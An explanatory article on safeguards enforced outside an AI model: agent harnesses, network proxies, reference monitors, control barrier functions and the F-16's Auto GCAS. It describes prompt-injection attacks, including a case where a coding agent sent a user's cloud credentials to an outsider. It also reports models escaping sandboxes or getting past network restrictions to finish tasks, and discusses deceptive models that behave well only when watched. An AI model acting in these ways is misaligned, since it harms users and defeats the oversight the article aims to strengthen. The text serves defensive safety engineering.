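# Safeguards that do not depend on the model's cooperation: runtime limits for machines and software agents

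## What a safeguard outside the model is

A safeguard outside the model is a limit on what an AI system can do, enforced while the system runs by something other than the system itself. The general term is runtime envelope. Examples include a governor that holds a robot arm below a set speed, a bank's cap on what a purchasing program may spend in a day, and a closed environment in which a coding assistant can run programs but cannot reach the internet. None of these depends on the system understanding or agreeing with the limit.

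Engineers have put such limits on machines for a long time, and on computer programs since at least the 1970s. These limits matter for AI because language models now take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is a model that acts over many steps by calling tools, with little human input between steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an agent as a system in which the model chooses and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. The effects can be irreversible, according to the survey, as with an unauthorised payment, a wrong recommendation about medication or a collision.

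Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Safeguards outside the model mainly limit the blast radius. Better training has made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown because people give capable agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 its developers routinely gave it that access.

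### From a request to its effect

A language model only produces text. Other software has to read that text and act on it before it can change anything in the world. That software, often called a harness, runs in a loop. It passes the conversation to the model, looks in the reply for a tool call (a request that other software do something, such as run a command or send a payment), carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation.

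Suppose a user types "send this file to my accountant". The model replies with a tool call that names an email tool, a file and an address. The file has not been sent yet. The call is a few lines of text that the harness may or may not act on.

The harness is the earliest enforcement point, meaning a place between a request and its effect where a rule can stop it. It can block the call because the user never gave the agent an email tool or because the address is not on a list of permitted recipients, or it can hold the call until a person approves it. If the harness lets the call through, the email tool starts and tries to open the file. The operating system will block this if the agent's environment does not include that folder. Next, the tool opens a network connection. A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, can check the destination against a list and drop the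 connection. Finally, the mail service checks the credentials that arrive with the message and may have its own limits on how much an account can send. After that, the accountant has the file and no rule can bring it back. A log entry will record the event, but Anthropic notes that when an attacker has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call".

A safeguard can also check a tool's result before the harness adds it to what the model reads next. In two of its products, Anthropic routes tool calls through proxies that apply file and network rules to outgoing calls and can inspect the results that come back.

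Different information is available at each of these points. The harness has the whole call, including the recipient and the file name, so it can apply a rule about accountants. The operating system has a file path and the identity of the running program. The network proxy has a destination and perhaps the content. Because the harness has the most information, rules placed there often work for a narrow tool such as "send email". They work much less well for a tool such as "run this command", since a short command can start a program with many effects that the command's text does not reveal. The operating system and the proxy have less context, but they handle the file accesses and network requests that the program actually makes.

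### Tendencies and limits

Most work on making models safe changes how likely a bad action is without making it impossible. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, give it a system prompt (standing instructions that it reads before the user's), and add classifiers, which are smaller models that flag suspicious inputs or actions. Anthropic likewise distinguishes defences at the model, which shape what the agent tends to do, from the environment, which sets a hard boundary on what it can reach. If a password never enters the environment where the agent works, the agent cannot leak it, whether a careless user, an attacker or the model would have caused the leak.

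Prompt injection is the best-measured example. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. Anthropic describes an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

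In its May 2026 account, Anthropic reported that such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The two numbers are compatible. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100. Rounding in the 0.1% could explain why the reported figure is lower. A failure rate that looks negligible for one email is therefore more worrying for an agent that reads hundreds of them.

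Even so, these figures somewhat overstate the model's resistance to attack. In the system card (a developer's report of its tests) for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic explains that the benchmark covers 19 scenarios, that its attacks came from a pool people had developed against earlier models, and that the latest models have largely saturated it. Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on older Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on, 2.3% of attempts against Opus 4.7 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 60% of the scenarios. Extra safeguards around the model lowered the second figure to 25%. Without them, the formula for independent attempts would predict a success in nearly every scenario, so the successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios, while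 the model withstood every attempt in others.

Later models do better, at least on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, and contrasts this with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. But zero in 129 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3% on scenarios of the same kind, and is weak evidence about other kinds. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for coding tasks, it succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios against the later Claude Fable 5.1, and in 36 with detectors for injected instructions switched on. Without the detectors, every successful attack came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which the deployed system uses for requests that a classifier has flagged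 as possibly related to hacking. Anthropic counted no successful attacks among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

How an attack reaches a model matters as much as how strong the model is. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup. The prompt also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences depend on what the user wants, and the user appeared to have asked for this. A rule that blocked access to the credentials file or blocked the outgoing connection would have protected the credentials in all 25 runs.

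Hard limits block legitimate actions as well as harmful ones. An agent that cannot send email, for example, cannot email the accountant. A list of allowed addresses cannot separate a sensible message from a foolish one to the same address, as a well-trained model can. That is a good reason to use both kinds of defence, as Anthropic does. But a safety assessment should treat them separately, because a model's measured rate of resisting attacks applies only to the attacks that were tried, while a limit holds for every attack, provided that it works.

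### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, computer security researchers had to work out what makes a limit effective. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, and any of those programs might try to take control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in each cell. The mechanism has to meet three requirements.

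1. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, then those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
2. It must be tamper-proof. A check that the checked program can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a sort of reference monitor. However, programs needed the operating system for tasks like input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements as the mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,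 far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

Anderson required the enforcement mechanism to be small so that it could be tested completely. People are more tempted to drop this requirement than the others because it looks like a matter of taste. Attacking a system is not a substitute for complete testing, because it can only reveal flaws. If a hired team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. Injection benchmarks have the same limit, so an improving score does not become a guarantee. A classifier can also fall short of this requirement. The harness can run it on every call and keep it out of the agent's reach, but if the classifier is a neural network, nobody can test it completely.

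In the example of the file and the accountant, all outgoing traffic must pass through the proxy, not only the traffic of well-behaved programs. The agent must not be able to edit the list of permitted addresses, and someone must have checked the proxy's code. Anthropic's experience supports the last requirement. Across its products, the standard isolation software, which attackers had been testing for years, held up, and the parts that failed were ones the company had written itself.

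Even a perfect reference monitor depends on other things working correctly. Anderson listed several that his did not cover: user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The trusted base of a safeguard is all the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for it to hold. It includes whoever wrote the rules, because the mechanism will enforce them even if they permit something by mistake.

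### Three sources of harm

The most obvious source of harm is the model's own mistakes, such as misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong folder. These mistakes aren't attempts to get around the agent's limits, and even a rough limit will catch many of them. More capable models make fewer of them, but according to Anthropic they are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its models have escaped a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, to finish a task. In under 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic examined while monitoring Opus 4.8 before release, the model tried to get past a network restriction, sometimes successfully. In one case, it reasoned that the restriction was probably a misconfiguration blocking a legitimate task. The model was mistaken about what it was allowed to do, but at the restriction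 itself, such an attempt looks the same as an attack.

Outsiders who steer the model, usually through prompt injection, are harder to stop because they look for gaps in the limits and can try again. A user who orders something harmful also steers the model, but Anthropic treats such misuse as a separate category. The distinction matters in practice because the user usually has the authority to loosen the limits. Asking the user to approve each action is a weak defence in either case, since people approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests.

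The third case is a model with aims of its own. This is troubling if the model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well when it expects to be checked while pursuing other aims. There is much less evidence for this than for the other two cases, and automated monitoring of Opus 4.8 found no long-running strategic deception. That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be for mistakes, because a model that behaves well under observation would produce the same record. Failure rates from tests help little against such a model because it could choose when to fail. Limiting its access still helps if the model cannot get around the limit.

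People told Anderson's panel that it was paranoid to worry about a hostile agent among the cleared users. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) therefore uses only the term "malicious user", which covers both foreign spies and disgruntled employees and avoids futile arguments about motive. The designer assumes the worst about the program and asks what it could reach. A designer can treat an AI agent the same way without believing that it is malicious or deciding whether it has aims at all.

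Any runtime envelope can therefore be assessed by what it observes, what it can stop, and what it relies on. A network proxy observes where the accountant's file is going, but may have no information about why. It can stop a connection to an unlisted address, but not a foolish message to a listed one. It relies on the list, on the person who wrote it, and on the operating system to route all traffic through it.

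## Control barrier functions: keeping a machine inside a safe set

Commands to a moving machine are harder to check than network requests, which a proxy can compare against a fixed list. Driving forward at 3 m/s is harmless in the middle of a warehouse but dangerous a metre from its wall, so the limit has to depend on where the machine is. It also has to take effect early, because a moving machine cannot stop instantly.

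A control barrier function expresses such a limit mathematically. It is non-negative on the safe set (the states that count as safe) and limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. A safety filter between the controller and the motors uses the function to change each proposed command as little as needed to keep the system inside the set. *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), describes applications to cars, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking robots.

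### States, commands and the safe set

The state of a machine, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. The control input, u, is whatever the controller sets, such as the force on the wheels. An equation called the dynamics gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The term f(x) describes what happens without any command, such as a rolling cart continuing to roll or a drone falling. The term g(x)u describes what the command adds.

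The designer then chooses a function h so that h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe set, with h(x) = 0 on its edge. For a robot that must stay out of a circle, h could be its distance from the centre minus the radius. The aim is forward invariance, meaning a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found the exact condition for a system to stay inside a safe set. A smoothly moving system can leave the set only by crossing the edge, so it stays inside if and only if h is not falling on the edge, where h = 0. This is a poor rule for a machine because it has no effect until the machine reaches the edge, and then the machine has to stop at once. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere, so a robot that had backed away from a wall could never approach it again.

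Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between these two:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any function that is zero at zero and increases with h. Far from the edge, where h is large, h is allowed to fall quickly, but the allowed rate shrinks as h approaches zero. On the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so h must not fall, which is Nagumo's condition.

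The simplest choice for α(h) is a positive constant α times h. The fastest decline that the condition allows is then dh/dt = −αh, whose solution, h(0)e^(−αt), shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Any motion that meets the condition keeps h at least this large, so a system that starts with h above zero never gets to zero. If noise pushes the machine outside the safe set, h becomes negative and −αh becomes positive, so h has to rise, which brings the machine back towards the set.

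The condition is also not very restrictive. Ames, Coogan and colleagues show that if at least one controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set with a well-behaved boundary, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of α.

### Finding the nearest safe command

By the chain rule, dh/dt equals ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h is the slope of h in each direction. The command u appears only once, multiplied by a known quantity, so at any instant the condition divides the possible commands with a straight line (or a flat plane, if there are several motors), and the commands on one side are acceptable. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, the machine can carry out at least one acceptable command.

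The filter picks the acceptable command nearest to the one that the controller requested:

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the requested command is acceptable, it is already the nearest acceptable one, so it passes unchanged. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable commands, and a single formula gives it when there is one constraint and no limit on the motors. Controllers built on quadratic programs have run between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

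### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose that a cart stands on a track with a wall 10 m ahead. Its state is its position x, starting at 0, and its command u is a speed, which for now it can change instantly. Then dx/dt = u. The safe set is everything in front of the wall, so h = 10 − x and dh/dt = −u. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x)

The limit at the start is 5 m/s. If the controller ignores the wall and requests 3 m/s throughout, the filter passes the request unchanged until x = 4, where the limit is 0.5 × 6 = 3 m/s. The filter then reduces the speed to 2 m/s at x = 6, 1 m/s at x = 8 and 0.25 m/s at x = 9.5. During this slowdown, the remaining distance to the wall halves about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero. The filter allows a request to reverse at any time.

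A larger α gives the controller more freedom. With α = 4 per second, the cart could keep going at 3 m/s until it was 0.75 m from the wall. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes larger values as less restrictive but more myopic. For this imaginary cart, the larger value is just as safe as the smaller one.

### What the brakes can do

Real carts cannot change speed instantly. If the brakes can slow the cart by at most 4 m/s², it needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, which is 1.125 m from 3 m/s. The filter with α = 4 would start to slow the cart at 0.75 m, and the cart would hit the wall. The proof is valid only for a cart that can change speed instantly. The filter with α = 0.5 would have worked, since it never requires more than 2.5 m/s² of braking on this track. That would have been luck, because neither h nor the dynamics includes the braking limit.

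The remedy is to put the brakes into h. The state is now the distance to the wall, d, and the speed towards it, v, while the command is the acceleration, a. The new function is

h = d − v²/8

which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. At d = 10 m, a cart moving at 8 m/s needs 8 m to stop, so h = 2 and the cart is safe. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m, so h = −2.5. It has not touched anything yet, but no command can save it. The highest safe speed at that distance is about 8.9 m/s.

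With this h, the brakes are always strong enough to satisfy the condition. The rate of change is dh/dt = −v − va/4, and full braking (a = −4) makes it zero, which meets the condition at every safe state. The filter usually steps in before full braking is necessary. If the controller's command is to hold 8 m/s at 10 m, then with α = 0.5 the condition becomes a ≤ −3.5, so the filter brakes at 3.5 m/s².

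*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), separates the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken a rule, but it is unsafe because it cannot stop in time. The viability kernel is the largest set of permitted states that some controller can keep the machine inside. For a car driving straight at a wall, a function of the same form as the one above describes this set.

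Ames, Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed unless there is a slower car ahead. Their first barrier function was the distance to the car in front minus the distance covered in 1.8 seconds at the current speed. In a simulation, a car with a target speed of 22 m/s came up behind one that started 150 m ahead at 10 m/s. The filter kept the required gap, but it commanded acceleration and braking beyond typical comfort limits. They then derived a simple, cautious barrier function and a more complicated one with a larger safe set, both of which include the maximum braking force.

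### What the proof assumes

The requested command u_req appears in the quantity to be minimised but not in the safety condition. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the request comes from a careful engineer's program, an untested neural network or someone trying to crash the cart. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) add in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the requested command also has no effect on whether the quadratic program has a solution. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that checking the filter does not get harder as the controller gets more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they replace the controller.

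This is a different kind of evidence from the prompt-injection figures in the previous section, which applied only to the attacks that testers had tried. But the proof does make assumptions about everything else:

1. The dynamics are correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount.
2. The filter has the true state, or an estimate with a known maximum error.
3. The function h covers every danger that matters, and its slope is not zero at the edge of the safe set.
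4. The machine starts inside the safe set.
5. At every safe state, the actuators (motors, brakes and so on) can deliver some command that satisfies all the constraints at once.
6. Every command passes through the filter, which updates often enough to approximate the continuous motion in the equations. The resulting command must also change smoothly enough with the state for the equations to have a single solution.

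Nagumo's test can fail without the slope condition in the third item. If the cart's filter used h = (10 − x)³, dh/dt would be zero at the wall at any speed, and a check at the edge would approve driving into the wall. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often cite simplified versions of Nagumo's theorem that hold only under such conditions. It also notes that the smoothness requirement can be dropped if the barrier condition holds in a region around the safe set as well as inside it.

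A hostile controller cannot invalidate the proof, but it can determine which safe states the machine visits. The proof's assumptions therefore have to hold throughout the safe set, including in states a sensible controller would never enter. Even a long run of successful tests with a sensible controller provides little evidence that the assumptions hold in those states.

### Errors in the model and the sensors

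Suppose the floor slopes towards the wall, so that the first cart moves up to 0.2 m/s faster than its command. With α = 0.5, the worst case is now dh/dt = −0.5h − 0.2, which settles at h = −0.4. The filter would therefore let the cart travel 0.4 m past the wall's position.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues proved the general version in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2015). If a disturbance is small enough, the system stays in or returns to a slightly larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the size of the disturbance. A small error in the model therefore leads to only a small violation, which is fairly reassuring. A designer who cannot accept any violation can build in a margin, such as subtracting 0.2 m/s from the cart's speed limit. The cart then stops 0.4 m short of the wall on a level floor, and the designer has to know the largest disturbance in advance.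 Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer applies when reality differs from the model by more than that.

Sensor error causes a similar problem. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most ways of making barrier functions robust still assume the filter has the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed a stricter condition, that a single command be safe for every state consistent with the estimate. If the cart's position could be wrong by 0.5 m in either direction, the filter would treat the wall as 0.5 m closer than it appears, and the cart would stop between 0 and 1 m from the real wall. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

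The loss can be much greater than half a metre. If a robot's sensors cannot distinguish an obstacle slightly to its left from one slightly to its right, there may be no single command that is safe in both cases. The method also depends on a reliable maximum error. For a neural network that reads camera images, engineers can usually only estimate this maximum from test images, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the filter was supposed to remove. Safety therefore still depends on the camera software, even if it may no longer depend on the controller.

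### Constraints that act only through acceleration

The first cart's filter works because a speed command changes h immediately. Most machines have motors that produce force, which changes the speed first and the position later. If h = 10 − x and the command is an acceleration, then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the command. The command therefore cannot affect whether the condition holds, and the filter has nothing to adjust. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears, which is two in this case.

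The usual remedy is to apply the idea twice. The designer first requires that v ≤ p₁d, as for the original cart, and then treats p₁d − v as a new barrier function with its own rate p₂. The second condition does contain the acceleration:

a ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v

Functions built in this way are called exponential control barrier functions, and the method extends to any relative degree. Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe its use in simulations of a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres means a fall. The barrier functions guided the moving foot onto the stone by keeping it inside one circle and outside another.

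The remedy makes the safe set smaller, because the machine now has to start with an acceptable speed as well as an acceptable position. With p₁ = 0.5, the cart may not exceed 5 m/s at a distance of 10 m, although its brakes could stop it from 8 m/s. With p₁ = 1, it may travel at 10 m/s, which is too fast for the brakes to stop it in time. The construction contains no information about the brakes, so accounting for their limits is a separate problem. In 2016 Ames, Xu and colleagues called the design of barrier functions for high relative degree with limited actuators an open question. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 addresses parts of that question.

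### When no command is good enough

The quadratic program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, if the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver or if two safety conditions conflict. The filter then cannot return a safe command, so the designer must decide beforehand what the machine should do when this happens.

With one constraint, the solution is to shrink the safe set until the actuators are strong enough to keep the machine inside it from any state in the set, as the formula d − v²/8 does. Such formulas exist only for simple machines. For others, a computer can simulate a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and use the smallest margin along the way as h. (The next section covers controllers that carry out such manoeuvres.) This takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, and approximate methods tend to exclude some safe states.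 *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) shows that a machine with less control authority also needs a later deadline for getting back to safety.

Satisfying several constraints at once is harder. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a command satisfying all of them always exists, assuming unlimited actuators. With limited actuators, such a command may not exist even in a simple system. Mousavi and colleagues consider a point that moves along a line, with five safety constraints and an acceleration between −2 and 2. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, a state that the original design accepts as a starting point, one constraint requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, so no allowed command satisfies it.

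The method finds in advance the states where the program has no solution. For linear systems with straight-edged safe sets, and constraints that act on the input in suitable directions, it gives inequalities that describe exactly where a solution exists. A standard optimisation then checks whether this region covers every permitted state. In the example, after two of the constraints are made more cautious, any common value of at least 7/19 for the final rate provably works, and the paper uses 0.4. These choices reduce the set of permitted starting states. The method also identifies conflicts that no choice of rates can remove, in which case the designer has to change the limits or the machine.

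The same paper includes a simulated aircraft with three limits, on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load, and only two controls, the ailerons and the rudder. A filter for the first two limits enforced both but let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter for all three kept the load to 0.00771 g and the other two within bounds. However, the certificate applies to a simplified linear model in continuous time. The simulation used a more realistic aircraft with updates every hundredth of a second, so its result is evidence, but not proof, that the filter keeps such an aircraft within all three limits.

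Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026), in *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, reach a similar conclusion for a filter that adjusts the target given to a controller rather than the controller itself. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for meeting the input and output limits together. Their design procedure first searches for settings that work and, if there are none, relaxes the input limit. The second part of the paper gives examples, including flight control and some in which the limits are fundamentally incompatible with the original actuators. Relaxing the input limit helps only if the real actuator has the extra capacity, for instance because the designer had set the limit below what the hardware can do.

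A machine can also measure, as it moves, how close it is to having no available command that satisfies every constraint. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a margin for machines that move among neighbours. Each available command is scored by how much room it leaves on its tightest constraint, and the margin is the highest score. The margin is zero or more exactly when some available command satisfies every constraint. This gives some warning, but the margin depends on the neighbours' most recent accelerations, so a sudden swerve can make it out of date.

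Another approach is to let the safety constraint give way when necessary. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a barrier function learned by a neural network and allows slack in the barrier constraints but never in the actuator limits. In a racing evaluation, the optimization problem had a solution at all 74,590 control steps, which is impressive for fast motion. This does not show that every step was safe, because safety is only approximate when the barrier is learned.

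### Side effects: runaway states and stuck machines

A filter can do exactly what its designer asked and still cause harm. Suppose the cart balances an upright pole. When the pole tips towards the wall, the controller has to drive the cart towards the wall to get it back under the pole. A filter based only on the distance to the wall slows the cart, so the pole falls even though h stays positive and the cart never touches the wall.

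Choi and colleagues study this kind of failure, in which the filter keeps h ≥ 0 while a part of the state that h does not cover grows without limit. They propose minimum-phase conditions, which test whether the uncovered part can remain stable when the filter pushes only away from the edge. If these conditions and some further requirements are met, such as a large enough decay rate in the barrier condition, the whole state stays bounded. To use this test, the designer has to analyse the whole machine and may have to reject a barrier function that looks sensible. The choice of safe set can also cause the problem. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is some safe set for which every controller leads to unbounded motion from some starting states.

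More often, a filter leaves the machine stuck. For example, a robot's target may lie directly behind a round pillar. The controller commands motion straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the command that leads into the pillar. When the robot faces the pillar head-on, that part is the whole command, so the robot stops and stays there. Control theorists call this stopping point an undesired equilibrium.

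Mestres and colleagues show that these points always lie on the edge of the safe set, and that choosing a different h for the same set, or a different α, does not remove them. Under mild conditions, a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle has an odd number of these points, and therefore at least one. If there is only one, it is unstable, and the robot gets past it from almost any starting position. If there are three, one of them is stable, and a robot that starts anywhere in the region around it will get stuck there. In three dimensions, a system can also circle forever on the surface of an obstacle.

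A steep enough α rules out endless circling in two dimensions and keeps the motion bounded when the obstacle is bounded. It does not remove the resting places, though, and a steep α made the second cart brake too late.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains the controller with the filter in place. In a test with one circular obstacle, the original controller got stuck from a region of starting positions. After training, every simulated path reached the target. One unstable resting place remained, which is the best possible result for a linear controller. Because this method changes the controller, it does not help with a controller whose goal is to stay stuck. The filter can prevent a collision whatever the controller does, but getting past the pillar still depends on the controller.

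## Backup controllers and shields for machines

A safety filter adjusts commands a little at a time. Engineers can instead leave the main controller alone until the last safe moment and then switch to a simpler one. This design, called the Simplex architecture, needs no barrier condition, but it requires a manoeuvre that reliably gets the machine out of danger. Hobbs and colleagues call both approaches runtime assurance, because in each an unverified controller operates the machine while a verified component enforces the limits.

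### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has a primary controller, a backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The primary controller may be a neural network, a human pilot or a program too complicated to verify. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line.

The monitor has to switch while the backup controller can still succeed. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe for machines too complicated to analyse in advance, it does the following at every control step:

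1. It predicts the state that the machine would reach if it carried out the primary controller's command.
2. It simulates the backup controller taking over from that state.
3. It checks that the simulated machine breaks no limit on the way and ends up somewhere it can remain safely, for example at rest.
4. If the check succeeds, the monitor lets the command through. If not, it hands control to the backup controller immediately.

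The monitor accepts a command only if the backup controller could still recover the machine afterwards. So if the machine starts in a recoverable state, it will still be in one when the monitor rejects a command.

The cart from the previous section needs v²/8 metres to stop. Suppose it is 10 m from the wall and its controller is set to hold a speed of 8 m/s. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the cart covers 0.8 m between checks. The monitor accepts the steps to 9.2 m and 8.4 m. The next step would take the cart to 7.6 m, less than the 8 m it needs to stop, so the monitor applies the brakes at 8.4 m. If it keeps them on, the cart stops 0.4 m from the wall. The barrier function with α = 0.5 would already have been braking hard at 10 m.

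If the monitor switched one step late, the cart would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s. If it switched a full second early, the cart would stop 8.4 m away, which is safe but useless if its job is to load a shelf by the wall. Hobbs and colleagues call the late switch a missed detection and the early switch a false alarm. A larger margin reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the machine. Lift doors, for example, should reopen if there is any doubt that closing is safe, because passengers delayed by a false alarm can take the stairs.

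The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, a primary controller that keeps giving the same commands will steer straight back towards the limit, and the machine may jerk as control switches back and forth. Many systems therefore keep the backup controller in charge until another condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a human's approval.

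Where a formula such as the cart's d − v²/8 exists, the monitor can skip the simulation and check the next state against the formula. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. It also checks only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them.

The backup controller does not have to be trustworthy, because the monitor can store the last recovery path that passed its check and follow that path if the controller later fails to produce another that passes. Engineers can therefore use even a neural network to propose recoveries, but the monitor, the simulation and the machinery that follows the stored path still have to work.

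### A fielded system: Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to fighter aircraft, with the human pilot as the primary controller. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness or no longer know which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

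Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. It continually predicts the path a recovery would take. When that path, with a safety margin, would touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

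Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

In 1995, researchers studied when an automatic takeover would interfere with a pilot. They had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers compared these times with the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that a takeover less than 1.5 seconds before that moment would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

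In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot did not respond to the cockpit's spoken warnings or the instructor's radio calls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

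The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the laboratory and NASA. The head of the company's Israeli division gave a newer count of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots when she announced that Israel's F-16s would also receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are due to get it.

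This is unusually good evidence for a runtime envelope because the rescues happened in ordinary flying rather than in a test. However, a count of rescues does not give a success rate without the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system is capable of preventing 98% of these crashes, but the count of rescues cannot confirm that figure.

The system's record also comes from pilots who wanted to survive. They can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or switch the system off. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. These exemptions make sense for a cooperative pilot. But if the primary controller were an untrusted program, an off switch it could use would violate Anderson's requirement that a safeguard be tamper-proof, and nothing would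 check the program's commands whenever an exemption applied.

### Shields: working out forbidden actions in advance

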